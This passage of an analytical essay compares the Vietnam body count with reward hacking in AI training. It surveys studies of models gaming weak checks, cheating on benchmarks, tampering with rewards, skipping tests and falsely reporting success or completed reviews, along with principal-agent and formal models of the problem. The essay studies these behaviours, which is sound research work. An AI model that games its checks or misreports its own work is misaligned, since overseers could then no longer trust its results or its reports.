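The clearest evidence of the reward's own effect comes from training the same model twice with different checks. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, using a 7-billion-parameter model and logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle described some trains, listed which ones went east, and asked for a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car".

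One check tested only whether the answer sorted the listed trains correctly. A model could pass it by listing the eastbound trains by name, without finding any rule. The other check renamed the trains before testing the answer, so a list of the old names would fail while a real rule would still work.

In the run with the weaker check, the researchers also scored the answers with the stricter one. The two scores rose together for about 250 steps. Then the stricter score levelled off while the weaker check's score kept climbing, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. When the researchers trained the model on the stricter check instead, the gap stayed near zero. The runs differed only in the check, so this is direct evidence that a weak check can cause reward hacking, though it comes from a single pair of runs with one fairly small model and one kind of puzzle.

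Helff and colleagues also tested several finished models on 1,000 puzzles each. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano took the shortcut 368 times, and the larger GPT-5 only 4 times. GPT-5 mini never took it at its lowest reasoning-effort setting but took it more than 80 times at its highest. Across all models, 40 shortcuts came from the easier half of the puzzles and 458 from the harder half.

Eight models that, as far as the researchers could tell, had not been through RLVR took no shortcuts. Two of the three OLMo models, whose developers openly describe using RLVR, also took none, which weakens the case that RLVR causes shortcuts. The third, which had more of the same training, took 13. The researchers also had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Training on checked success evidently can lead to this shortcut, but doesn't always.

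Improving the check reduces reward hacking but may not eliminate it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning (2026)* compared two AI judges as sources of reward for medical and science answers. The weaker judge agreed with a reference panel 76–82% of the time and the stronger one 92%. Training with the stronger judge reduced reward hacking, but the model still got credit for some points that the panel rejected.

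Moya and colleagues tried auditing accepted answers to establish whether they were correct, and used the results to steer the model's updates away from exploits. With a quarter of accepted answers audited, the digit-replacing model reached 95.2% correct, compared with 2.2% under ordinary training. They also proved that the training record alone cannot guarantee that exploits will be detected, because a check returns the same verdicts whether all the answers it accepts are correct or some are wrong. Likewise, MACV could not have learned how many of the dead were farmers from more Ninth Division reports.

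Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has found these problems in its commercial training. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to add excessive caveats to get a reward meant to encourage honesty. During a month-long review that began in April, the company flagged more than 10% of its training environments, which are the tasks together with their tools and checks. That figure includes environments flagged for broken tasks and misconfiguration as well as reward hacking.

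Anthropic then trained a large model on 80 environments that it knew to be hackable. In later simulations, the model attacked computer systems and tampered with its own reward function. Before this training, the model misbehaved less in the cybersecurity simulations. The comparison is useful because the model is the same and the environments came from real training. But Anthropic chose these environments for their flaws, and an ordinary training mix would contain a much smaller share of them. Anthropic also says that cheating in training is not the only cause of such behaviour.

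### Tests of finished models

Most published figures on reward hacking come from tests of finished models, and outsiders can seldom inspect how those models were trained. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an early baseline in June 2025, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. In its tests, OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large collection of tasks, and in roughly 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run.

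Training cannot explain the difference, since METR tested the same model. METR suggests that o3 may have cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the entire scoring program. The tasks may also have been harder, and the model worked through different software. These rates are probably too low, because METR's two methods of finding suspicious runs each missed cases that the other caught.

O3 gained nothing by cheating in these tests, because an evaluation neither rewards the model nor updates it. METR treats the cheating as evidence of what o3 learned in training, where similar tricks probably did earn rewards. The inference is reasonable, but METR did not observe the training. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans to cheat followed the user's intention, it answered no every time.

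METR also paid people to attempt its tasks, and paid them more for higher scores. It knew of only one who cheated in the way the models did, although a few cheated in simpler ways, such as starting the clock late. The financial incentive was evidently not enough to make most of them cheat.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on longer technical jobs, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Each job had an honest solution but also allowed shortcuts, such as finding the answers in a file the model had no reason to open, or skipping a step and inventing the result. Thaman scored correctness and exploits separately, so a right answer copied from a leaked file counted as both a success and an exploit.

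The exploit rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Models that displayed their reasoning explicitly justified 72% of their exploits, often as ordinary efficiency. In one case, a model reasoned that, with limited time, it should generate plausible performance figures to submit a valid report. This resembles Schwarzkopf's invented 250, though the model's stated reasoning may not be what produced the behaviour.

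DeepSeek-V3 exploited only 0.6% of the tasks, though it has the same architecture and initial text training as DeepSeek-R1-Zero. After that initial training, V3 learned mainly from examples of good answers, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. V3 exploited fewer tasks than R1-Zero in all four task families, and the 95% confidence intervals (0.1–2.6% for V3 and 10.0–18.5% for R1-Zero) do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

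The comparison cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because everything after the initial training differed. V3 learned from examples that may have discouraged cheating, and R1-Zero's lack of them could explain part of the gap. Thaman accepts this and calls the comparison observational. The two Claude models with no detected exploits were also trained partly with reinforcement learning, so it is compatible with a low exploit rate.

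Thaman then made the environment harder to exploit by restricting access to files, protecting the scoring system and verifying intermediate steps. Averaged across the models, the exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. This hardening removed opportunities to cheat without changing the models, unlike the stricter check in the train puzzles, which changed what the model learned.

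The low rates also rose on harder versions of the same jobs, with the same shortcuts available. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate went from 0% to 1.8% and R1-Zero's from 13.9% to 22.3%. Claude's increase is too small to be convincing alone, but the rates rose for all 13 models. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their exact rates are weak evidence about current models.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) covers a wider range of tasks. Only three of its eight settings involve programming or a command line. In one of the other five, a model acts as a salesperson on the last day of the quarter and can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. This quota is similar to the quotas for enemy dead that some officers described to the Army War College.

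The researchers compared four pairs of openly available models. Each pair had an earlier version and a later one that developers had trained further to reason through problems. The later version gamed its task more often in every pair, by between 32% and 170% in relative terms. The average increase was 301% in the three coding settings and 43% in the others. The pairs came from different developers, so a quirk in one company's methods probably doesn't explain the increase. But one pair includes DeepSeek-V3, so this result is not entirely independent of Thaman's.

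Greater ability probably explains some of the increase. Earlier versions sometimes made too little progress on the complicated tasks to have a chance to cheat. In one pair, the further training also included learning from preferences between answers, so reinforcement learning was not the only change. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the gaming comes from exploits that training rewarded and how much from the general style of reasoning it produced.

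The train puzzles show that training on a weak check can cause exploitation, and reasoning models tend to exploit their tasks more than their predecessors did. It is still unknown how much of any particular commercial model's behaviour comes from its rewards. A developer could learn more by fixing the suspect rewards and repeating the training, but outsiders lack the environments and computing power to do that for the largest models.

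### Rewards for military models

There is no public evidence that anyone has trained a language model on battlefield outcomes, such as enemy dead or targets destroyed, but the public record can't rule out secret programmes. Developers could train other kinds of military software, such as a controller for simulated air combat, on simulated kills. There is also no public account of the rewards used to train the models in military systems. Even for commercial models, little information is public, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had no access to the training environments of the leading models they tested.

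This rules out the most direct comparison, in which the officer and the AI agent are both rewarded for dead enemies. A general-purpose model adapted for military use would more likely have habits from earlier training, which may have rewarded it for passing software tests, solving mathematics problems or satisfying a judge. The comparison is then between the body count and those checks.

Habits learned on one kind of task can appear in another. The reasoning models in the eight-setting study were trained on mixes of tasks that included mathematics and programming, yet most also gamed customer service, sales or other non-coding tasks more often than their predecessors. Neither that study nor Anthropic's experiment tested anything like a damage report after an air strike, so the size of any effect in military work is unknown.

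The rewards also come at a different time. Superiors who had read an officer's reports could promote him during the war, but a model gets most of its rewards before anyone uses it. If it later files a false damage report, nothing reinforces that behaviour unless a developer uses the records for further training.

If a developer did so, the Vietnam precedent would fit much more closely. Someone would have to report the outcomes, and often only the units involved could. If the Ninth Division's reports from Operation Speedy Express had served as the reward, training would have counted all 10,899 reported dead as successes and reinforced shooting a farmer as strongly as shooting a guerrilla.

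## Measure how often AI agents report success they did not achieve

An AI agent can hack a reward and still report truthfully what it did. For example, an agent told to fix a bug might make the check pass by disabling the test that detects the bug, then tell the user it did so. Another agent might leave the tests alone, fail to fix the bug and report success, which misleads the user without hacking the reward. An agent can also do both, by disabling the test and reporting that the bug is fixed.

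To count false success reports, researchers need to record both what the AI agent claimed on each attempt and the result of a check outside the agent's control.

### Claims against outcomes

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recorded both claimed and actual success for AI agents controlling a simulated two-armed robot. It tested nine configurations, each a model plus the software that runs it, on 25 tasks such as stacking blocks and opening a microwave. Each configuration tried every task three times, for 675 attempts in total. The agent ended an attempt by sending a "done" command and stating whether it had succeeded. A hidden program then judged the physical result and never showed the agent its verdict.

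This table combines the counts for all nine configurations.

| What the AI agent claimed | Verified success | Verified failure |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 173 | 74 |
| Failure | 2 | 72 |
| Nothing | 9 | 345 |
| Total | 184 | 491 |

The 74 attempts in the top right are the false success reports. They give two different rates:

- As a share of failures, they are 74 out of 491, or 15%. This is how often an AI agent that fails goes on to claim success.
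- As a share of success reports, they are 74 out of 247, or 30%. This is how often a user who reads a claim of success is reading a false one.

The second rate depends on how often the AI agent succeeds as well as on how it behaves when it fails. GPT-6 Astra also claimed success in 15% of its failures (3 of 20), but because it completed 55 of its 75 attempts, only 5% of its success reports (3 of 57) were false.

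If an AI agent succeeds in a share *s* of its attempts, reports every success, and claims success in a share *f* of its failures, the false share of its success reports is

f(1 − s) / [s + f(1 − s)]

If *f* is 15%, under 2% of the AI agent's success reports are false on tasks it completes nine times in ten, and about 38% are false on tasks it completes one time in five. Users who give the same AI agent harder work should therefore trust its success reports less, even if its behaviour after a failure hasn't changed.

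Most failed attempts ended without any claim, which complicates both rates. This nearly always happened because the AI agent had used up its allowance of commands or simulated time. If we leave those attempts out, 74 of the remaining 146 failures, or 51%, ended in a false success report. Claude Sonnet 5 made only one such report, but it ended 70 of its 75 attempts without a claim, so the low number is poor evidence that it is honest.

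*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* has a larger sample of 9,876 customer-service conversations in which AI agents handled requests such as flight changes and refunds. The final state of the database showed that 1,730 of them had failed. In 616 of the failures, or 36%, the agent claimed in its closing message to have completed an action. Even if all 8,146 successful conversations ended with a success report, 7% of all success reports would be false.

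Agents falsely reported success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but in only 3% of failed telecom support tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result independently. The telecom tasks differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that check.

The same work also found a rate of 76% for AI agents handling email, payments and shopping. That figure comes from older models such as GPT-4o. It excludes 3,120 runs in which the AI agent stopped without reporting a status, so it is more comparable to the robots' 51% than to their 15%.

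### Unfinished reviews

An AI agent can also falsely report how much work it did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* tested this with five long file-review jobs, including a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs. Twelve models did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the jobs, leaving 1,140 runs. The material was short enough to fit in each model's context window. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent had seen at least one line unique to it.

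Even by this lenient standard, the agent missed at least one file in 774 runs (68%). It falsely claimed the review was complete in 409 of those runs (53%), did not mention the gap in 213 (28%), and admitted it in 152 (20%). The researchers call the first two groups misleading, and together they make up 80% of the incomplete reviews.

Results for individual models change greatly depending on whether failing to mention unfinished work counts as a false report of success. Grok-4.6 falsely reported a complete review in 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, the lowest rate of the twelve models, but in another 54 its reports did not mention that the review was incomplete.

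AI agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed more of the planted defects (77%) than those that falsely claimed a complete one (58%). But a user who reads the admission knows that someone still has to check the rest.

A follow-up experiment shows how the choice of denominator can reverse a conclusion. The researchers ran six of the models 600 times with a ban on passing work to helper agents, and 600 times with an instruction to use them. With helpers, the models were less likely to disclose that a review was incomplete, and the misleading share of incomplete reviews rose from 81% to 94%. But far fewer reviews were incomplete, so the number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183, or from 46% to 31% of all runs.

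The table presents the main results in comparable terms. For the file reviews, a failure is an incomplete review, and a false success report is an explicit claim that the review was complete.

| Test | False success reports | Share of failures | Share of success reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot tasks, all configurations | 74 | 15% of 491 | 30% of 247 |
| Robot tasks, GPT-6 Astra only | 3 | 15% of 20 | 5% of 57 |
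| Customer service | 616 | 36% of 1,730 | at least 7% |
| File reviews | 409 | 53% of 774 | at least 53% |

The file-review rates are high partly by design. The researchers chose large, scattered collections of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. The results are a good reason to be wary of agents' reports on long, tedious reviews, but they are a poor estimate of how often agents falsely report success on everyday tasks.

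### Reports from real projects

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* is the best evidence on everyday work, because it uses sessions developers recorded while working on public software projects. The researchers sampled sessions at random, took one report from each, and compared 435 reports with the records of what the AI agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%).

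This is a rate per report, and the denominator includes reports of successful work. It counts reports that falsely claimed success, but also reports that gave the wrong number of files or named the wrong component as the cause of a fault.

In one case, a user reported errors about missing database tables. The AI agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables. Without checking that this worked, it told the user that the change "ensures tables exist". The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When the user objected, the AI agent reread the routine and found that it discarded every block of database commands, because each block began with a comment.

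This case comes from a second collection of 339 claims that users had challenged and AI agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. Multiplying this by the 37% would not give the share of all reports that overstate success, because the second collection contains only errors that somebody noticed. A user quickly discovers that a program still crashes, but may never discover that the explanation for an earlier crash was wrong.

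Complaints have the same problem. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, and found 6,623 descriptions of failures in how the agents handled delegated work. In 679 of these (10%), the agent had misreported its own actions. One user found that an agent had not changed one of the 15 files it reported changing. The paper put another 127 (2%) in a separate category, for agents that appeared to succeed without doing what the user wanted. One of these agents had been told to make failing tests pass, and marked them to be skipped.

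The 10% is a share of complaints, so it does not mean that AI agents misreport one task in ten. The two figures also do not show that false reports are five times as common as hacked checks, because users don't post about hacks they never notice. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity* cites a similar share of known problems from another team, which attributed 23% of the problems it found in 20,574 coding sessions to inaccurate self-reports.

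Mittal and colleagues warn against reading their Reddit figures as prevalence, and they surveyed 73 experienced users to test this. The types of failure people posted about most were not the ones most participants had experienced. The rank correlation between posts and experience was 0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no correlation. Participants also expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice, which suggests that complaints are least useful for measuring those failures.

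### Invention, guesswork and miscounting

A false body count could arise in at least three ways. An officer might invent a figure because his superiors demanded one, as Schwarzkopf said he did. He might guess in good faith at deaths he could not see. Or he might count the bodies correctly but assume that all of them were enemy soldiers. Similarly, an AI agent can report false success because it was rewarded for claiming success, because it mistakenly believes an unfinished job is done, or because it concludes more than a partial test showed.

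Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested the first cause by changing the reward. They asked small models whether a short program was correct. A model could answer "buggy" and supply an input that made the program fail, which a checker could confirm, or it could answer "correct", which was rewarded without a check. A model could therefore always earn the reward on a buggy program by falsely answering "correct".

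Let *b* be the reward for answering "correct", *r* the reward for a confirmed bug, and *p* the chance that the model's attempt to demonstrate a bug works. The bluff earns *b* and the honest attempt earns *pr* on average, so honesty should survive training when *pr* is greater than *b*. Before this training, one of the models demonstrated bugs in 73.5% of its attempts. If both rewards were 1 point, the bluff would earn 1 and honesty would average 0.735, so the reward for a confirmed bug would have to be at least 1.36 times as large to remove the bluff's advantage.

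The results fitted this rule well. Across the programming tasks, a set of logic puzzles and a mathematics test, no run above the threshold ended with honesty at 20% or less, which Bottman and Oblomkov define as collapse. Honesty could either collapse or survive in runs slightly below the threshold, because practice sometimes improved the model's honest attempts enough to make them worthwhile. Rewarding bug reports too heavily caused the opposite error. When *pr*/*b* reached 3, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

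In one version of the logic puzzles, a simple statistical tool could still recover the right answer from the model's internal activity after its honesty had dropped sharply. The model still had the information, so it was closer to inventing answers than to guessing. However, these were small models judging material they had been given, rather than AI agents describing their own work, and the researchers had deliberately built the incentive to bluff.

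The evidence that rewards cause false reports in commercial models is less direct. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity*, OpenAI has attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. Three later OpenAI models still claimed to have completed a review in 48% of the runs where they had not. Nobody ran o3 on the same reviews, so the training may have reduced false claims without eliminating them.

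A model could also learn to report success it did not achieve without ever being rewarded for a false claim. If the training tasks were easy enough that it always finished them, its reports of success would all have been true, and training would have given it no reason to stop making them when a job was too long to finish.

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, look up values such as an account balance, and rigged every lookup to return nothing usable. When the lookup returned an explicit error, the model reported the failure honestly in all 172 cases. When the lookup returned "ok" with missing or damaged data, the model answered dishonestly in 97 of 516 cases, usually by stating a value that the data did not support. That rate reached 45% when the lookup replaced the value with the word "redacted".

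When Sethi and colleagues added one sentence requiring the model to state whether the lookup had worked before answering, the number of dishonest answers fell from 97 to 6. The model could usually recognise a quiet failure once it had to classify it, so not noticing the problem explains few of the original errors. Schwarzkopf also knew that he had no figure when he reported one. The experiment does not show why the model supplied a value, but training is one possible reason.

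Conclusions from partial tests are the easiest cause to identify, because the record contains both the test and the claim. In one coding case, an AI agent rebuilt a plugin and started it successfully with a mock-up of the program it was meant to work with. The agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung with the real program. The test result was accurate, as a body count in the Mekong Delta might have been, but it did not show that the plugin would start with the real program. Of the 339 admitted claims, 56 were conclusions from partial tests.

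Even here the record shows where the reasoning went wrong but not why. The AI agent may have misjudged what the mock-up could prove, or training may have made it quick to consider the job finished once any test passed. The false claims to have reviewed every file are even harder to classify. An AI agent that says it read a file it never opened may have lost track after reading a hundred others, or may have produced the sentence that usually ends a review.

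These studies can therefore distinguish claims with a partial basis from claims with none, and Sethi and colleagues' experiment can distinguish failures the model cannot recognise from those it can recognise but does not report. Only an experiment that changes the reward, as Bottman and Oblomkov's did, can show that the reward caused the false claim. None of the four studies of AI agents' reports changed the reward, so we cannot tell from their rates how many false success reports resemble Schwarzkopf's 250 and how many are ordinary mistakes.

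## Put the commander and the AI agent into one model

Economists have a standard model for situations like the body count. A principal sets the goal and the metric, and a subordinate does the work and receives the reward. The principal cannot see everything the subordinate does, so it judges the work by the metric. The same model partly fits a designer who trains an AI agent.

In *Performance Measurement in Military Operations*, Blanken and Lepore (2012) adapt the principal-agent model to armies at war. They assume that a professional army uses all the resources it has, whereas economists usually worry that workers will do as little as they can. The principal therefore only has to worry about what the army uses its resources for, such as combat or economic development.

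The principal wants a high true value *v*(*a*, *ω*), which depends on the subordinate's action *a* and on the state of the world *ω*, such as the enemy's strength. It can't observe *v*, *a* or *ω*, and sees only a metric *p*(*a*, *ω*). The subordinate observes the state before it acts. The principal ends the war once it is certain that *v* has reached its goal.

The subordinate is one of two types. A goal-driven subordinate (type 0) takes the action with the highest *v* and ignores the metric. A metric-driven subordinate (type 1) takes the action with the highest *p*. The subordinate knows its type, but the principal can only assign a probability *μ* to its being goal-driven.

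Blanken and Lepore took the contrast between the types from a 1975 essay by the management scholar Steven Kerr, which he updated in 1995 as *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*. American soldiers in both 1944 and 1968 wanted to go home. A soldier in 1944 could go home when the war was won, so he had a reason to take the next hill. A soldier in 1968 went home when his one-year tour ended, regardless of how the war was going.

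Kerr's contrast between the soldiers of 1944 and 1968 explains less than it seems to. One soldier's effort in 1944 hardly changed the date of victory, so he could have let others take the hill. The soldier of 1968 had a reason to stay alive, but that is different from a reason to raise the body count. In Blanken and Lepore's account, the subordinates who pursued the metric were career officers and sergeants, who wanted citations and promotions. Blanken and Lepore treat the whole military as a single subordinate, which leaves out the soldiers' wish to survive.

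A goal-driven subordinate also has to understand how its actions affect *v*. Blanken and Lepore argue that the US military in Vietnam did not know how to use force to build a stable South Vietnam, and would have fallen back on the metric even with better motives. Their second type therefore includes both a careerist and a well-meaning officer who doesn't know what else to do.

### What the principal learns and what the subordinate does

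A metric affects the war in two ways. The principal learns something from the reading, and this information depends on how readings differ between the outcomes that can occur. A metric-driven subordinate also changes its actions to raise the reading, and its incentive to do so depends on how readings differ between actions in the same state.

Blanken and Lepore illustrate this with an enemy who is either weak or strong. A direct attack works best against a weak enemy and an indirect attack against a strong one. The principal wants a value of at least 10. The table shows the true value of each combination of enemy and attack, and the readings from three possible metrics.

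| Enemy | Attack | True value *v* | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Metric 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Direct | 20 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Weak | Indirect | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Strong | Direct | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Strong | Indirect | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A November 2012 draft by Blanken and Lepore had the values 2 and 5 reversed, which contradicted their statement that the indirect attack suits a strong enemy. They swapped the two numbers in the version accepted for publication.

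Metric 1 gives perfect incentives. It is 1 for the right attack and 0 for the wrong one, so a metric-driven subordinate always chooses correctly. But the principal then sees a 1 every time and cannot tell whether the operation was worth 20 or 5, so it keeps fighting even after it has reached its goal.

Metric 2 gives the worst possible incentives, because it leads the subordinate to choose the worse attack against either enemy. Against a weak enemy, the subordinate attacks indirectly, which raises the reading from 0 to 1 but lowers the true value from 20 to 0. Against a strong enemy, it attacks directly for a reading of 2, and the true value is 2 instead of 5. The principal still learns exactly what happened, because a reading of 1 can only mean a weak enemy and a reading of 2 a strong one.

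The principal has that full information only if it knows that the subordinate is metric-driven. A goal-driven subordinate facing a strong enemy would also produce a reading of 1 on metric 2, with a value of 5. A principal unsure of the subordinate's type could not distinguish that outcome from a weak enemy attacked in the wrong way, which has a value of 0.

### What follows from misplaced trust

Blanken and Lepore prove that when a subordinate is metric-driven but the principal thinks it might be goal-driven, the principal spends too much on information and too little on incentives.

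To prove it, they reduce each metric to two numbers, its information *x* and its incentive quality *y*. Improving either one brings diminishing benefits, and the total cost depends on *x* + *y* and rises ever faster. They also assume that information is equally useful with both types, and that the best choice includes some of each quality. At that choice,

I(x) = (1 − μ)G(y) = C′(x + y)

where I is the benefit of a little more information, G the benefit of slightly better incentives with a metric-driven subordinate, and C′ the extra cost. Incentives matter only if the subordinate is metric-driven, so the principal multiplies their benefit by 1 − *μ*.

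Suppose, in arbitrary units, that I(x) = 10 − x, G(y) = 10 − y and C′ = x + y. A principal who knows the subordinate is metric-driven chooses about 3.3 units each of information and incentives. If the principal thinks there is a 20% chance that the subordinate is goal-driven, it chooses about 3.8 units of information and 2.3 of incentives. If the subordinate is certain to be goal-driven (*μ* = 1), which is how Blanken and Lepore describe the Second World War, the principal should use no incentives.

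The second result is that the principal will think the war is going better than it is. For any reading, its estimate of the true value is

μE₀ + (1 − μ)E₁

where E₀ is the average value behind that reading with a goal-driven subordinate and E₁ the average with a metric-driven one. If E₀ is higher, any trust in a metric-driven subordinate makes the estimate too high.

E₀ should be higher because a metric-driven subordinate gets the highest reading it can in every state. A goal-driven one that reaches the same reading without aiming for it probably had better conditions, and it also made better use of them. Under metric 3, for example, a reading of 1 means a strong enemy. A goal-driven subordinate would have attacked indirectly, for a value of 5. A metric-driven one gets the same reading from either attack, so it might have attacked directly, for a value of 2. A principal who thought the two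 types equally likely, and assumed a metric-driven subordinate would attack directly, would estimate 3.5. If the subordinate was metric-driven and did attack directly, the real value was 2.

Blanken and Lepore's proof assumes that the metric's incentives are imperfect and that the principal does not revise *μ* after seeing the reading. It also needs two technical conditions:

- any reading that a goal-driven subordinate produces in one state, a metric-driven one produces in some state;
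- for any given action, a state with a higher reading also has a higher true value, and the reverse.

These conditions make excessive optimism a likely consequence of misplaced trust, but they don't guarantee it. The argument works if the states rank from worse to better in the same order whatever the subordinate does. Otherwise, a metric-driven subordinate might produce a given reading in a state where even its second-best action is worth more than the best action in another state, and the principal would then be too pessimistic. In the attack example, the states don't rank in one order, because a strong enemy is worse for a direct attack but better for an indirect one.

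Vietnam supports the prediction only in part. Blanken and Lepore cite Westmoreland's confident public statements of November 1967 and official statistics that put the crossover point in December 1966. But they define the principal as the leadership in Washington and the subordinate as the forces in the field, so Westmoreland's statements don't show what the principal believed. A historian they quote found a shared belief in victory in Saigon and Washington. However, McNamara had private doubts from 1965, and Blanken and Lepore say it is unclear whether the principal understood its subordinate. They chose the values of *μ* and the type to fit two wars they already knew about, so the wars illustrate the model but don't test it.

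### The same terms in training

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and a model at any point in training is one such policy. A policy's return is its expected total reward. Its true return is what that total would be if the reward measured exactly what the designer wanted. Most of the military model has a counterpart in training.

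| Term | Vietnam | Training an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Leaders in Washington | Designer |
| Subordinate | US forces in Vietnam | Model in training |
| State *ω* | Enemy strength, loyalties of the population | The task, including any flaws in its tests |
| Action *a* | Division of effort between combat and other work | Steps the AI agent takes |
| True value *v* | Progress towards a stable South Vietnam | True return |
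| Metric *p* | Body count | Reward |
| Bonus | Promotions, medals, time off | No payment; training changes the model |
| Type 0 | Works for stability whatever headquarters counts | Does the task whatever the check accepts |
| Type 1 | Raises the count | Does whatever the check accepts |
| Probability *μ* | Washington's trust in its forces | Designer's trust in the model |

The types describe behaviour, so an AI agent can act like a metric-driven subordinate whether or not it pursues reward.

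Few subordinates, human or AI, belong entirely to one type. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) replaces the two types with a number *λ* between 0 and 1, which measures how far the evaluation, rather than the designer's real goal, drives an AI model's behaviour. If an aspect of the work has importance *w* to the designer and weight *r* in the evaluation, the model behaves as if that aspect's importance were *λr* + (1 − *λ*)*w*. If the evaluation ignores the aspect, *r* is 0 and only (1 − *λ*)*w* remains.

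For example, an AI agent might divide its effort between passing tests and keeping the code readable. The designer cares equally about both, but the evaluation covers only the tests. Suppose both weights are 1 and the quality of each aspect grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. At *λ* = 0, the agent splits its effort evenly. At *λ* = 0.5, it puts 80% into the tests, and the total value falls by about 5%. At *λ* = 1, it ignores readability, and the total value is 29% lower than at *λ* = 0.

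Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is inevitable whenever an evaluation covers fewer aspects of quality than the designer cares about, provided *λ* is above zero. They count any neglect of unmeasured aspects as reward hacking, which is broader than most definitions. They also argue, less convincingly, that a single overall score cannot solve the problem because it compresses many aspects into one number. In their own model, the designer's goal is also a single number, the weighted sum of all the aspects, and a score equal to that sum would cause no distortion. The distortion comes from aspects that are missing from the score or weighted wrongly in it.

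They suggest estimating *λ* by comparing an AI model's behaviour with and without evaluation. That comparison could miss habits left over from training, which METR suspected were behind o3's cheating. A model that keeps those habits when it isn't being evaluated would behave the same in both conditions, so its estimated *λ* would be close to zero.

### Rewards that can only help

Blanken and Lepore ask which metric a principal should choose. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a designer can safely train on an imperfect one, which they call a proxy. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

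Jₚ(π) < Jₚ(π′) and Jᵥ(π) > Jᵥ(π′)

where Jₚ is the return according to the proxy and Jᵥ the true return. Moving from π to π′ would then raise the score and make the real result worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the score can never lower the true return.

One of their examples is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Whether leaving something out is harmless therefore depends on how much the omitted parts are worth together.

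Randomness makes the requirement much stricter. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all randomised policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or gives every policy the same score. The one exception is when the true reward gives every policy the same score. Their proof covers environments with a finite number of situations and actions. Language models usually generate words partly at random, so this result fits them more closely than one about fixed choices.

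Even Blanken and Lepore's metric 1, with its perfect incentives, fails this test. Suppose weak and strong enemies are equally common. A commander who always attacks directly has an average reading of 0.5 and an average true value of 11. Another commander correctly attacks strong enemies indirectly, but attacks weak ones directly only 10% of the time. His average reading is higher, at 0.55, but his average true value is only 3.5. Metric 1 would never rank two commanders in the wrong order if they had to choose one fixed attack for each kind of enemy.

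The commander with the highest possible reading on metric 1 still makes the best choice every time. Metric 1 therefore gives perfect incentives to a subordinate that maximises it completely, but a partial improvement in the reading can come with a much worse result, and training proceeds by partial improvements. Training may never take the harmful route, though, and Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Their definition also counts routes that training would almost never find. In their example, a dishwashing system happens to solve climate change. It would score badly on dishes and very well on the true reward, which is enough to make the dishwashing proxy hackable.

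For any fixed, finite set of policies, they prove that there is an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward in a non-trivial way. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by requiring that the policies differ in more than one direction in how often they take each action in each situation. Two policies are not enough, because if one has a higher true reward, a proxy can only rank them the same way, reverse the order or score them equally.

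Other researchers consider the definition too strict to be useful. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a result should count as reward hacking only if its true reward falls below a set minimum. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a formal version by Laidlaw and colleagues, in which a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than a chosen reference policy. Metric 1 is not hackable under this definition, because no reference policy can do better on the true reward than the policy that maximises Metric 1.

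During training, a designer can look for the pair of policies by comparing the model before and after an update. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats a rising proxy return with a falling true return as a working sign of excessive optimisation, but adds that some exploits don't show it. In the train puzzles, for instance, the stricter score levelled off instead of falling.

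### Where the translation fails

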